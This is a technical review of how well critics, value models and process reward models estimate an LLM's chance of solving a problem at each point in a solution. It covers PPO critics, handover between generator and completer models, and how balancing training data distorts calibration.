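Wang and colleagues tested whether a critic's estimate at least moves in the same direction as V between neighboring points in a solution, using the measured success rate for V. In one solution, the language model went from the correct equation sin² x = 0 to the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. V fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Over all the solutions, the standard critic's estimate moved in the right direction 50.34% of the time after 100 training updates and 45.91% after 500.

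The result is clearly poor, but the decline is hard to interpret. The score leaves out ties, which became more common during training, so the remaining intervals may have been harder. In many of them the change is only noise, and even a perfect critic would get its direction right half of the time. The researchers repeated the test using only changes larger than one standard error, but about a third of pure-noise changes would pass that filter too.

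A critic can also score below 50% without having learned something backwards. If V tends to rise slowly and fall suddenly, rises will be more common than falls. If 60% of the changes were rises, a critic whose estimates drifted downward through every solution would score 40%. A rule that always predicts the more common direction would be a better baseline than 50%.

### A critic that adds up small changes

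The critic that Wang and colleagues propose adds up one learned change in the log-odds per token. If f is the network's output for each prefix, the estimate after t tokens is

$$v_t=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(h_i)\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The first output sets the starting estimate, and each later output adjusts it. Training uses log loss to compare every estimate with the final outcome. An output at token 100 affects every estimate after it, so it receives a training signal from all of them. A standard critic instead makes a separate prediction at each token.

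With the language model fixed and both critics trained with the same loss, the new critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, against 50.7% for the standard one. For changes larger than one standard error, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. When the language model and critic trained together, the gap widened to between 3.9 and 6.8 points at the last four of five checkpoints. On AIME, the new critic also had a lower absolute error than the standard one at every position tested.

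The language models improved much more than these small differences would suggest. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model solved an average of 45.9% of problems across seven math benchmarks after training with the new critic, compared with 37.5% after standard PPO. Part of the gain may come from the loss function, since switching a standard critic to log loss also improved results, though not as much as the new design did.

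One of the reported gains is weak evidence that the new critic's estimates are better. Training makes a token more or less likely depending on the sign of its *advantage*, which here is the outcome minus the critic's estimate. Wang and colleagues report that, at the last four checkpoints, the sign of the new critic's advantage matched a rollout-based reference 15 to 20 points more often than the standard critic's did. But any estimate strictly between 0 and 1 gives a positive advantage for every success and a negative one for every failure. The standard critic's estimates are not bounded, so it can output 1.1 for a solution that succeeds and give it a negative advantage. Keeping estimates between 0 and 1 helps training by preventing such errors, but a critic could do this by always outputting 0.5. It would then get the same score as the new critic on the same prefixes.

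The new critic's error still grows near the end. Besides the general reasons above, the critic's design may contribute, because a mistake in one output stays in the total until later outputs cancel it.

Its outputs also seem too small to follow sudden changes. Wang and colleagues report that the adjustments average −0.0005, with a standard deviation of 0.0021. A fall in V from 0.73 to 0.50 changes the log-odds by 1. With a standard deviation that small, at most about one token in 200,000 could produce such a change. If these figures are typical, the critic will need hundreds of tokens to register a fatal error made in a single token.

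The critic may also err at the very start of a solution. Its starting log-odds average −0.027, with a standard deviation of 0.005. If that is the spread across problems, its initial estimate is between 0.490 and 0.496 for almost every problem. For a problem with a base rate of 0.02, that estimate would be wrong by about 0.47 before the first token. The measurements on training problems begin a tenth of the way through each solution, so they would miss the part where this error is largest.

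### Calibration error that rises with the step number

Estimating value from token probabilities takes less computation because it requires no critic. In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one solution to each of 300 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Zhao computed a confidence between 0 and 1 for each step by averaging the log-probabilities of its tokens, adding 1.5 and applying the function σ above, then compared this confidence with whether the final answer was correct. ECE rose from 0.186 at step 0, the first step, to 0.312 at step 7.

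The model's confidence hardly varied as it reasoned, which is a reason to doubt that it became more overconfident. At step 0, all 300 values were between 0.802 and 0.818, so they fell into a single bin and the ECE was the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Accuracy was 63.0%, so that gap implies an average confidence of 0.816. Zhao notes that average confidence stayed nearly constant at later steps. If it stayed at 0.816, the ECE at each step gives the accuracy of the solutions that reached that step.

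| Step | Reported ECE | Implied accuracy | Implied ECE without adding 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.186 | 63% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.218 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.232 | 58% | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.256 | 56% | 0.06 |
| 7 | 0.312 | 50% | 0.01 |

Another result in Zhao's study supports this reading. The shortest 221 solutions were right 65.6% of the time, which leaves an accuracy of about 56% for the longest 79. That is close to the implied figures for steps 5 and 6, so the survivorship effect explains most or all of the rise in ECE.

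The last column shows how much the trend depends on the formula. Zhao also tried leaving out the 1.5, which puts confidence at about 0.497 and makes the model look underconfident at step 0, with an ECE of 0.133. That gap nearly disappears as accuracy falls toward 50%, so the same token probabilities would show calibration improving with each step.

The trend may not even hold for the same formula on more problems. On the full GSM8K test set, the same model answered about 90% of problems correctly, so a confidence of 0.816 would be too low. As accuracy fell among longer solutions, ECE would therefore shrink at first, and it would grow only if accuracy dropped below that confidence level.

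The sample at step 7 is also very small, and the paper lists it as 42 solutions in one table and 25 in another. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 8 percentage points for 42 solutions and 10 for 25. Token probabilities are still a poor estimate of V at every step, because the confidence they give hardly differs between problems.

### Before, during and after reasoning

A language model can also state its confidence in words. *CALIBER* trained two models to give a probability of success before reasoning and another after answering. It trained the first estimate to match the share of solutions to the same problem that succeeded, and the second to match whether the model's own answer was correct.

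The researchers report ECE only for the second estimate, but they give the average confidence before and after reasoning separately for correct and incorrect answers. Weighting these averages by accuracy gives the overall figures below.

| Test | 7B accuracy | 7B before | 7B after | 30B accuracy | 30B before | 30B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, similar to training | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
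| GPQA (science) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.45 |

On the math test, the larger model's estimate after reasoning had an ECE of 0.022. Its estimate before reasoning must have had an ECE of at least 0.11, because ECE can't be lower than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The later estimate also separated right from wrong answers much better. Before reasoning, the model's average confidence was only 0.02 higher on problems it went on to solve than on those it didn't, and this difference grew to 0.22 after reasoning.

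Reasoning does not always improve calibration, though. On TriviaQA, the smaller model's average confidence was 0.04 too low before reasoning and 0.08 too high afterwards, even though its estimates after reasoning separated right and wrong answers better.

The larger model's poor first estimates may be due as much to training as to position. Its average confidence before reasoning was between 0.88 and 0.93 on all four tests, although its accuracy ranged from 5% to 82%. The researchers say the reward for the first estimate is weak when they train everything together, because all solutions to a problem share one target. They trained the smaller model on the first estimate alone for 400 of 500 steps, but the larger one for only 100.

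They also swapped the two targets, so that the second estimate had to match the problem's success rate. For the larger model, this raised the ECE after answering from 0.022 to 0.087 on the math test and from 0.025 to 0.143 on GPQA. This is consistent with how critics that rely on the base rate behave, since information about the problem alone is least adequate at the end of a trajectory. The smaller model's ECE on the math test was slightly lower with swapped targets (0.024) than without (0.028).

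Researchers can study the estimates between the first and the last by training a *probe*, a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations (hidden states) as input. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) describes a probe for a reasoning model with eight billion parameters. The researchers divided the model's reasoning on MATH problems into chunks that each lead to an intermediate answer, and the probe predicted whether that answer would be correct. ECE was lowest, at 0.03, about 60% of the way through a chunk, but the Brier score kept improving until the end.

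A Brier score combines calibration error and remaining uncertainty, so the probe must have kept getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones after its calibration stopped improving. An evaluator who looked only at ECE would choose to use the probe at the 60% point, while one who looked at the Brier score would choose the end.

These positions are within a chunk, however, and a long solution may contain many chunks. A model can also reject an intermediate answer and then find the right one, so the probe's target is not the probability that the whole solution succeeds. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) comes closer to estimating that probability. It trained some probes on the success rates of rollouts from each prefix and others on final outcomes or on the step where the solution failed. Probes trained on rollout success rates would be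 natural ones to compare with critics position by position.

Hidden states also contain information about position. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a linear probe could predict with some success which tenth of a solution the model had reached, though less well in longer solutions. A value model that reads hidden states can therefore learn to adjust its estimates by position, but it can also learn to treat length as a sign of failure without judging the reasoning.

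### How training divides effort between positions

Developers can partly decide where in a solution a value model does well. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used only final outcomes to train models to score every prefix. In one experiment, they compared training-loss weights that rose steadily along each solution, stayed equal or fell steadily. They then tested each model on picking the best of 4, 16 or 64 complete solutions to MATH-500 problems and on finding errors in ProcessBench solutions.

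| Model | Emphasis in training | Accuracy when picking solutions | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion parameters | Late prefixes | 46.5 | 37.2 |
| | Equal | 45.2 | 39.1 |
| | Early prefixes | 43.1 | 40.1 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Late prefixes | 15.3 | 32.4 |
| | Equal | 14.3 | 34.0 |
| | Early prefixes | 14.2 | 35.3 |

Weighting the loss toward late prefixes helped with comparing finished solutions, and weighting it toward early prefixes helped with locating errors. The differences are modest but go in the same direction for both models. A critic's errors by position may therefore reflect how its developers weighted the loss as well as how hard each position is to predict.

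The results don't show which weighting gives the best calibration. Gao and colleagues trained their models with a margin that pushes scores for successful and failed solutions apart, and they caution that the scores are not strictly calibrated probabilities.

Their model could also err late in a solution because it scores each token and averages the scores so far, whereas the critic of Wang and colleagues adds them up. After a thousand tokens, each score has a weight of one thousandth, so a fatal mistake at that point would barely change the average unless its own score were extreme or many later tokens also scored badly.

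### Partial programs and software agents

There is little evidence on code, and most of it is indirect. Wang and colleagues trained a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model on scientific programming problems with both kinds of critic. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model scored 61.9% before this training, 57.6% after standard PPO and 73.1% with the new critic. Poor value estimates are one possible reason standard PPO made the model worse. But these scores are for finished programs, and the researchers measured the critics' errors by position only on math.

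Their training data would suit such a measurement because it splits 8,178 programming problems into 37,820 subproblems. An evaluator could run rollouts from the end of each subproblem instead of cutting programs at arbitrary tokens.

Bachmann and colleagues found that V generally changed more steadily in HumanEval programs than in AIME solutions. A steadier V should be easier for a critic to estimate, but the pattern may not hold for most software projects, which are much longer than HumanEval tasks.

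The robot experiments by Francis-Meretzki and colleagues are a closer comparison for agents that act over many steps. In those experiments, too, the weakness of training on the final outcome appeared late in an attempt. Unlike robots, software agents can often run tests partway through a task. A test result can change the chance of success a great deal in one step, so a value model's errors may depend more on whether the agent has run its tests than on how many steps it has taken.

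## What changes when a different model wrote the prefix?

The critics in the previous section predicted the success of the same model that had written the solution. But developers often use a process reward model trained on one language model's solutions to score another's. They may also split a problem between models, for instance by having a large model do the difficult part and a small one finish. A value estimate can then be wrong because the text differs from the value model's training data, or because the model that finishes the solution is weaker or stronger than the ones that generated that data.

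### Three roles

Besides the generator and the completer, a third language model, the *training completer*, can affect a value estimate. It produced the rollouts or finished solutions that the value model learned from.

V_C(h) is the probability that completer C succeeds when it continues from prefix h. This probability depends on the text of the prefix, not on the generator (the model that wrote it), so a value model that output V_C exactly would be correct on every generator's prefixes. In practice, the generator matters because it determines which prefixes occur, and a learned value model is more accurate on some kinds of text than on others.

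Suppose a problem has two stages, choosing a setup and doing the calculation, and a bad setup always leads to failure. A strong model chooses a good setup 90% of the time and then calculates correctly 90% of the time, so its base rate is 0.81. A weak model chooses a good setup 40% of the time and then calculates correctly 50% of the time, so its base rate is 0.20. A prefix that ends after a good setup has a value of 0.9 for the strong model and 0.5 for the weak one.

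Suppose the strong model wrote the prefix and the weak model will finish it. The outcome of the original solution is then a misleading label, because the strong model wrote the ending too. Nine in ten of these solutions succeed, but the weak model would succeed from the same prefixes only half the time. A correct forecast of 0.5 would therefore look far too low against these labels, and a value model trained on them would learn to output 0.9. The labels measure the generator's value, V_G, so measuring the completer's value, V_C, requires fresh rollouts from the completer.

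### Why the average value drifts

The same example gives the average success probability at each stage for every pairing of generator and completer.

| Generator | Completer | Before the solution | After the setup | After the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

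When one model does both jobs, the average stays constant, as the martingale property requires. When the models differ, it moves from the completer's base rate to the generator's. For a generator G, the expected change at the next token is

$$E_G[V_C(h_{t+1})\mid h_t]-V_C(h_t)=\sum_a\big[P_G(a\mid h_t)-P_C(a\mid h_t)\big]\,V_C(h_t,a).$$

The average value rises when the generator is more likely than the completer to choose tokens from which the completer can succeed. In the example, the strong model chooses a good setup 50 percentage points more often than the weak model. A good setup has a value of 0.5 for the weak model, so the first stage adds 0.25.

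The expected changes in value over a whole solution add up to b_G − b_C, the generator's base rate minus the completer's. Before the solution begins, the average value is b_C. Once the solution contains its final answer, the value is 1 or 0 regardless of which model would continue it, so the average is b_G. Reinforcement-learning researchers call the general result the performance difference lemma. The average can still fall before it rises, for example if a strong generator starts with a clever method that the weak completer can't carry out.

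Drift alone can create a trend in a value model's errors. The table below shows two forecasts for the weak model finishing the strong model's prefixes. One gives the strong model's exact values, and the other always gives the weak model's base rate.

| Stage | True average | Average error, strong model's values | Average error, weak model's base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the solution | 0.20 | +0.61 | 0 |
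| After the setup | 0.45 | +0.36 | −0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.81 | 0 | −0.61 |

One forecast improves along the solution and the other gets worse, even though the prefixes and the completer are the same for both. The base-rate forecast was calibrated at every position on the weak model's own solutions, but not when another model writes the prefix.

### When a weaker model takes over

*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift on the 5,000 test problems of MATH. Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 70B (the generators) wrote the solutions, and the smaller Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.1 8B (the completers) continued them from the points where 25%, 50% and 75% of the solution's total log-probability had accumulated. Surprising tokens therefore counted for more than routine ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the completer working alone in the "no prefix"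 column and the generator working alone in the last column.

| Generator | Completer | No prefix | 25% | 50% | 75% | Full solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | Gemma 1B | 36.3 | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 | 68.1 |
| Gemma 4B | Llama 8B | 47.8 | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 | 68.1 |
| Llama 70B | Gemma 1B | 36.3 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 | 60.8 |
| Llama 70B | Llama 8B | 47.8 | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 | 60.8 |

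A late prefix from a stronger model can greatly improve a weak completer's results. Gemma 1B went from 36% to 55% when continuing prefixes from Gemma 4B, but only to 42% with prefixes from the much larger Llama. Each prefix has one continuation, which is too few to estimate the value of any single prefix but enough for these averages, whose standard errors are about 0.7 points.

Llama 8B did worse with the first quarter of a stronger model's solution than with no prefix. It lost 5.6 points when the prefix came from its own family and 4.2 when it came from Gemma, so the drop can't be mainly due to differences in style between model families, which is how Lu and colleagues largely explain poor handovers.

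The prompt is a more likely cause. The researchers pasted the partial solution into the user's message after the question, so the completer was replying to the text instead of continuing it. It may have started over or read the fragment as part of the problem. As a simple control, each completer could continue its own prefixes in the same prompt. Its average success should then equal its accuracy when working alone, and any gap would measure the effect of the prompt.

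Lu and colleagues also scored every step of the finished solutions with a Qwen process reward model. When Gemma 1B took over from Gemma 4B at the 75% point, its accuracy was 19 points higher than when it worked alone, but the average step score rose only from 0.790 to 0.803. Anyone who used such scores as probabilities of success would have missed nearly all of the improvement. However, the scores were not meant as forecasts, since the model rates individual steps and the average was taken over finished solutions.

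### Answering at once or reasoning further

Both the completer's ability and its instructions matter. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three stronger models write reasoning for four weaker ones, and cut each piece into ten parts of roughly equal length. At each cut, they either made the weaker model answer immediately or let it continue the reasoning first. The problems came from AIME, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions) and ZebraLogic (puzzles whose solution is a grid of facts).

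When given the complete reasoning, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones, as the drift result predicts for the end of a solution. The gap averaged 0.2 percentage points on AIME, 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 3.6 on ZebraLogic, even though one of the completers solved only 16% of the AIME problems alone.

The instructions affected how early the improvement came. On AIME, the completers that had to answer immediately performed almost identically when they read the same generator's prefixes. In 94.5% of the cases where one of them eventually answered correctly, it first did so only after the answer had appeared in the prefix. In 88.1% of cases, completers that could continue reasoning first answered correctly before the answer appeared.

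Some of those early successes were on problems that the completer could solve without help. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked separately at problems it could not solve alone, and found 494 prefixes that led to a first correct answer without containing that answer. A language model classified about half of these prefixes as supplying an approach, such as a useful equation or a division into cases, and nearly all the others as supplying intermediate results.

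These figures may make the help seem to arrive earlier than it does. Each completer answered several times and only the most common answer counted, so a small rise in V could turn a wrong result into a right one. Looking for the first correct result across several cuts also makes it more likely that an early one is correct by chance.

On MMLU-Pro, the completers that had to answer immediately differed even without a prefix, and their ranking stayed roughly the same until close to the end, so their own knowledge evidently mattered more on this benchmark. On ZebraLogic, completers that had to answer immediately first succeeded after seeing 83% of the parts of the answer, while those that could reason further first succeeded after seeing 38%. The same prefix may therefore greatly help a completer that can reason further while barely helping one that must answer immediately.

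Zhou and colleagues, who defined the gain of a prefix, combined even more models. Seven generators wrote 20,000 solutions to MATH training problems, and six small completers ran eight rollouts each from six points between 10% and 90% of the way through. Average gain rose along correct solutions. Along wrong ones, it stayed near zero at first and then fell sharply, so the researchers suggest that wrong reasoning may not do harm immediately.

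That conclusion is doubtful, because the gains were standardized by subtracting each completer's average. Zero therefore means that completer's average gain, which may be well above or below no gain. The two curves would also separate if a single model wrote both the prefixes and the completions, because the solutions are sorted by outcome and V rises on average along those that succeed.

A more robust result is that completers with similar base rates ranked prefixes similarly, and that agreement fell as the gap in ability widened. A single set of value estimates therefore fits a group of completers less well when their abilities differ widely.

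### Completers with the same base rate

A value model needs more information about the completer than how strong it is. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, found that equally successful completers can respond very differently to text that doesn't belong in their solution. They chose 200 math problems that all 15 of their models had solved in eight attempts out of eight. They cut each model's own correct reasoning at five points and added the phrase "Wait. Let me think", followed by the first fifth of its reasoning about a different problem. The model then continued. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, next to their average scores on five math benchmarks.

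| Model | Benchmarks | Interrupted at the start | At 20% | At 80% | Average of five points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 97.0 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 21.0 | 70.5 | 88.5 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 32.5 | 74.5 | 82.5 | 71.8 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 16.5 | 29.0 | 44.0 | 33.4 |

Every model here has a base rate close to 1 on these problems, and the smallest one recovered best. A forecast based on the completer's base rate would be right for Qwen3-1.7B and wrong by more than 0.6 for AM-Thinking-32B. When the irrelevant text came from other models instead, the averages changed by less than five points for all but one model. Which model completed the reasoning mattered far more than which model wrote the prefix, although in an ordinary handover the prefix would be about the right problem.

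For most models, an interruption at the very start lowered the success rate most. When R1-Qwen-32B kept the first paragraph of its own reasoning, its success rate after the earliest interruption rose from 21% to 74.5%. Li and Goyal suggest that models use this paragraph, which usually restates the question, to stay on the problem.

Further training of the completer can change the values of prefixes it did not write more than it changes its ordinary results. In two small models, reinforcement learning raised benchmark scores by 5 to 8 points and recovery from interruptions by 15 to 29 points. A value model fitted to the completer before this training could therefore become outdated mainly on text that the completer did not write.

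Li and Goyal also tested whether good reasoning helps on problems that a model can hardly solve. They selected problems that a model had solved at most once in eight attempts, then gave that model 20% to 80% of a stronger model's reasoning. On problems that were hard for all ten models tested, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On problems that a model always solved alone, it succeeded at least 98% of the time with the same kind of help, so unfamiliar text did not cause the failures.

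The problems here were much harder for the completers than the AIME problems were, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the large improvements on AIME. The low success rate also suggests that V jumps late. The 9.2% is an average over four prefix lengths, so the rate for the longest prefixes would be only 37% even if they produced every success. If the stronger model's full reasoning ends in the correct answer, most of the rise in V must come in the last fifth of that reasoning.

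When each model had its own list of hard problems, success averaged 26.7%, and 18.6% of the prefixes already contained the correct answer. Even if all of those prefixes led to success, the other 8.1 points must have come from prefixes without the answer, which means about one in ten of those succeeded. The success rate reached 47% on programming problems, but with longer prefixes, most models did at least as well by answering immediately as by reasoning further. Success from a prefix that contains the answer may only require copying it, so evaluators should score those prefixes separately.

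### One reward model and six language models

None of these handover studies measured a value model's calibration. Park and colleagues did, but in their experiment each language model completed its own prefixes. They sampled eight solutions per problem from each of six models and ran eight rollouts from every prefix. The table gives the Brier scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main process reward model they tested, before and after they refitted it. Their AIME set has 60 problems from 2024 and 2025.

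| Language model | MATH500 base rate | MATH500 before | MATH500 after | AIME base rate | AIME before | AIME after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 | 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.205 | 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 | 0.041 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.154 | 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 | 0.073 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.101 | 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 | 0.072 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.161 | 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 | 0.078 |
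| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.148 | 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 | 0.069 |

On MATH500, the original scores had the highest error for the weakest model and the lowest for the strongest. Park and colleagues write in their abstract that overestimation is most pronounced when smaller models complete the reasoning, but those models had also written the reasoning they completed. On AIME the order nearly reverses, with the lowest error for the smallest Llama and the highest for R1-Qwen-7B, which solved the most problems.

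The reward model's average scores suggest why. Overestimates account for at least 96% of the squared error on AIME, so the average score is roughly the base rate plus the ECE. By this calculation, the reward model gave Llama-3.2-1B's prefixes about 0.24 and R1-Qwen-7B's about 0.65. Both models usually failed, but R1-Qwen-7B's text apparently looked much better to the reward model. At least on AIME, the differences in error seem to depend more on which model wrote the prefix than on which finished it.

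Swapping the completers would test this. If Llama-3.2-1B completed R1-Qwen-7B's AIME prefixes, the reward model would still score them at about 0.65, because the text would be the same. The success rate would probably be below 14%, so the overestimate would be larger than the one Park and colleagues measured.

### What refitting changed

To correct the scores, Park and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model on rollouts from 500 MATH training problems. This brought the training completer into line with the completer. They used *quantile regression*, which predicts a chosen point in the distribution of possible success rates instead of their average. For a quantile β, a prediction r and a measured success rate V̂, the loss is

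$$\beta\,\max(0,\hat V-r)+(1-\beta)\,\max(0,r-\hat V).$$

At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, so the best prediction is a cautious one that the measured success rate exceeds about 90% of the time. The refitted model outputs the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile to decide how many solutions to sample, and they computed the refitted scores in the table from the median.

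Refitting lowered the Brier score in all twelve comparisons. The improvement was greatest for Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500 and for every model on AIME. Simpler corrections, which only rescale the existing score, helped weak models on MATH500 but generally failed on AIME. Refitting similarly helped two other reward models, although one, ReasonEval-7B, was already fairly well calibrated.

The AIME results look more impressive than they are because the completers nearly always fail on AIME problems. A forecast of zero for every prefix has a Brier score equal to the average of V̂², which can't exceed the average of V̂. That average is about 0.027 for Llama-3.1-8B if prefixes succeed about as often as whole solutions. The refitted model scored 0.041, so always predicting failure would have scored better.

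Using the median may also leave some calibration error. Suppose a value model cannot distinguish among ten prefixes, six with V = 1 and four with V = 0. The median is 1, but only 60% of rollouts succeed. Forecasting the mean, 0.6, would be perfectly calibrated. Since values near 0 and 1 are common, the difference between the median and the mean could be large.

Refitting used the same language model to write the prefixes and to complete them, so the improvement could have come from matching the reward model to the generator, the completer, or both. Park and colleagues say the fine-tuned model uses information such as the step's position, but their pooled scores aren't enough to confirm this.

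### Does the training completer matter?

Some evidence suggests that a change of model matters, but it comes from how well value models guide a search rather than from their calibration. *PRM-BAS* (2025) compares two reward models for problems with images, one trained on data built with Qwen2-VL-7B and the other on data built with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When each guided Qwen2-VL-7B, the one trained on that model's own data did significantly better. A reward model trained on both sets still helped some language models that were not involved in its training. As in Park and colleagues' experiment, changing the data may have changed both the text and the success rates.

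Zhou and colleagues isolated the effect of the training completer better by keeping the prefixes the same and changing only how much weight each small completer had in the labels. A model trained on labels that gave most weight to weak completers was better at choosing among solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, while one trained on labels that favored strong completers was better for Qwen2.5-32B. But these solutions were already finished, so their success no longer depended on a completer. The models also learned from comparisons between prefixes, so their scores give rankings, not probabilities.

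### A crossed experiment

To separate the three roles, researchers would need to give the same prefixes to several completers and score the results at each position. Three language models would be enough for a useful start: a strong one, a weak one, and a second weak one with a similar base rate but different training. Each model would write solutions to the same problems and complete prefixes from all three models, giving nine pairings. Comparing the two weak models would show how much depends on something other than ability.

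The researchers would also train three versions of one value model on a separate set of problems. All three would see the same training prefixes, but each would learn from a different completer's rollouts. Scoring every version on all nine pairings would show whether errors depend on the model that wrote the prefix, the model that completed it, or the completer used in training.

The completer should continue the prefix as part of its own response, in the format it normally uses, and with only the tokens that remain under a common limit. In the three pairings where a model continues its own work, average success should stay the same at every position, provided that finished solutions keep their final values. If it changes, something is wrong with the prompt, the token limit or the sampling.

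At each token count, the evaluator would compare the value model with two simple forecasts. The first is the completer's base rate on that problem. The second is the average success rate on separate problems for the same generator, completer and position, which captures the drift without using the solution's text. A value model that can't beat the second forecast may have learned little more than to recognize a late prefix from a strong model.

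This would take a moderate amount of compute. Using 400 problems, four solutions from each of three generators, and five positions per solution would give 24,000 prefixes. Eight rollouts per prefix from each of three completers would total 576,000 rollouts, less than a tenth of the 6.72 million that Zhou and colleagues ran. Their released data already cross seven generators with six completers at six positions. If the files include each completer's success counts, other researchers could measure calibration for all 42 pairings without new rollouts. However, those completers are all small, and the problems come from the MATH training set, which is already in the training data of many value models.

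## What changes when prefixes are selected, edited or balanced?

Even if the same language model writes and completes every prefix, a value model's measured calibration depends on how the prefixes are selected or edited. Developers discard surplus failures to balance a data set, search algorithms keep the highest-scoring partial solutions, and people insert errors into some test sets.

A model that output the exact success probability V would stay calibrated however prefixes were selected, provided the selection depended only on their text. Selecting prefixes by how the solution ended, or by the value model's own score, causes more problems.

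### Balancing successes and failures

Suppose 20% of solutions succeed in ordinary use, and a developer wants a training set with equal numbers of successes and failures. The simplest way is to keep every success and a random quarter of the failures.

In general, let the developer keep each success with probability s and each failure with probability f. By Bayes' rule, the kept solutions that pass through prefix h have odds of success

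$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid h,\text{kept})}{P(\text{failure}\mid h,\text{kept})}=\frac{s}{f}\cdot\frac{V}{1-V}.$$

Here s/f is 4, so balancing multiplies the odds by four at every prefix. Write k for s/f and V′ for the success rate among the kept solutions. Then

$$V'=\frac{kV}{1-V+kV},\qquad V=\frac{V'}{V'+k(1-V')}.$$

The second formula corrects an estimate learned from balanced data, turning it back into a probability for ordinary use. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives an equivalent formula, which it credits to Dal Pozzolo and colleagues, and warns that the correction does not fix the model's other errors.

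| True value | After balancing (k = 4) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 0.9975 | 0.0075 |

Subtracting V from V′ explains the pattern:

$$V'-V=\frac{(k-1)\,V(1-V)}{1+(k-1)V}.$$

The numerator contains V(1 − V), the uncertainty about the outcome, which falls on average as an on-policy solution proceeds. Balancing therefore tends to distort calibration most at early positions. In the example below, V starts at 0.2, moves to 0.5 in 40% of solutions and to 0 in the rest, and ends at 0 or 1.

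| Position | True values | Values learned from balanced data | Average overestimate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Middle | 0.5 or 0 | 0.8 or 0 | 0.12 |
| End | 1 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0 |

A model that learned the balanced data perfectly would thus show large errors early and none at the end.

Balancing a test set instead makes an accurate model look too pessimistic. If the balanced set keeps every success but only a quarter of the failures, prefixes that deserve a score of 0.2 succeed half of the time. Fresh rollouts fully correct this if the model outputs V exactly, but only partly if it is merely calibrated. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to two equally common prefixes, one with V = 0.9 and one with V = 0.1. The balanced set contains more of the first, so prefixes scored 0.5 succeed 80% of the time by the original outcomes and 69% of the time by fresh rollouts. Counting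 each kept failure four times brings the success rate back to 50%.

AUROC does not reflect any of this. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) notes that AUROC stays the same if only the proportions of the two outcomes change.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured how much resampling harms the calibration of tree-based models on five tabular data sets. On census data with 24% positive cases, discarding negatives until the classes were equal raised ECE from 0.022 to 0.123. Over all five data sets, AUROC fell only from 0.850 to 0.839.

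The largest increase in ECE, from 0.008 to 0.395, came on a set with 1.4% positives. Liu attributes it mainly to the small training set left after balancing, about 50 examples. But the control experiment used another balanced sample of the same size, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of balancing. Balancing alone could explain the result, because a model that learned only the balanced base rate would always predict 0.5 and have an ECE of about 0.49.

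The correction also requires the kept solutions to be a random sample within each outcome. Liu found that the correction failed for a method that creates new positive examples by blending existing ones. It would fail in the same way if a developer kept only the shortest correct solution to each problem.

Many developers balance within each problem, which is harder to undo. Gao and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem, dropped every problem where all five had the same outcome, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each of the others. For a problem with base rate b, this multiplies the odds of a correct outcome by (1 − b)/b. A prefix with V = 0.5 then appears to have V = 0.8 if b = 0.2, and V = 0.2 if b = 0.8. These errors can cancel in a score pooled across problems, and correcting them requires each problem's base rate, which is unknown for a new problem. The filter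 also removes most problems that the model almost always solves or almost always fails. A problem with a base rate of 0.5 has a 94% chance of producing mixed outcomes in five attempts, compared with 10% for a base rate of 0.02.

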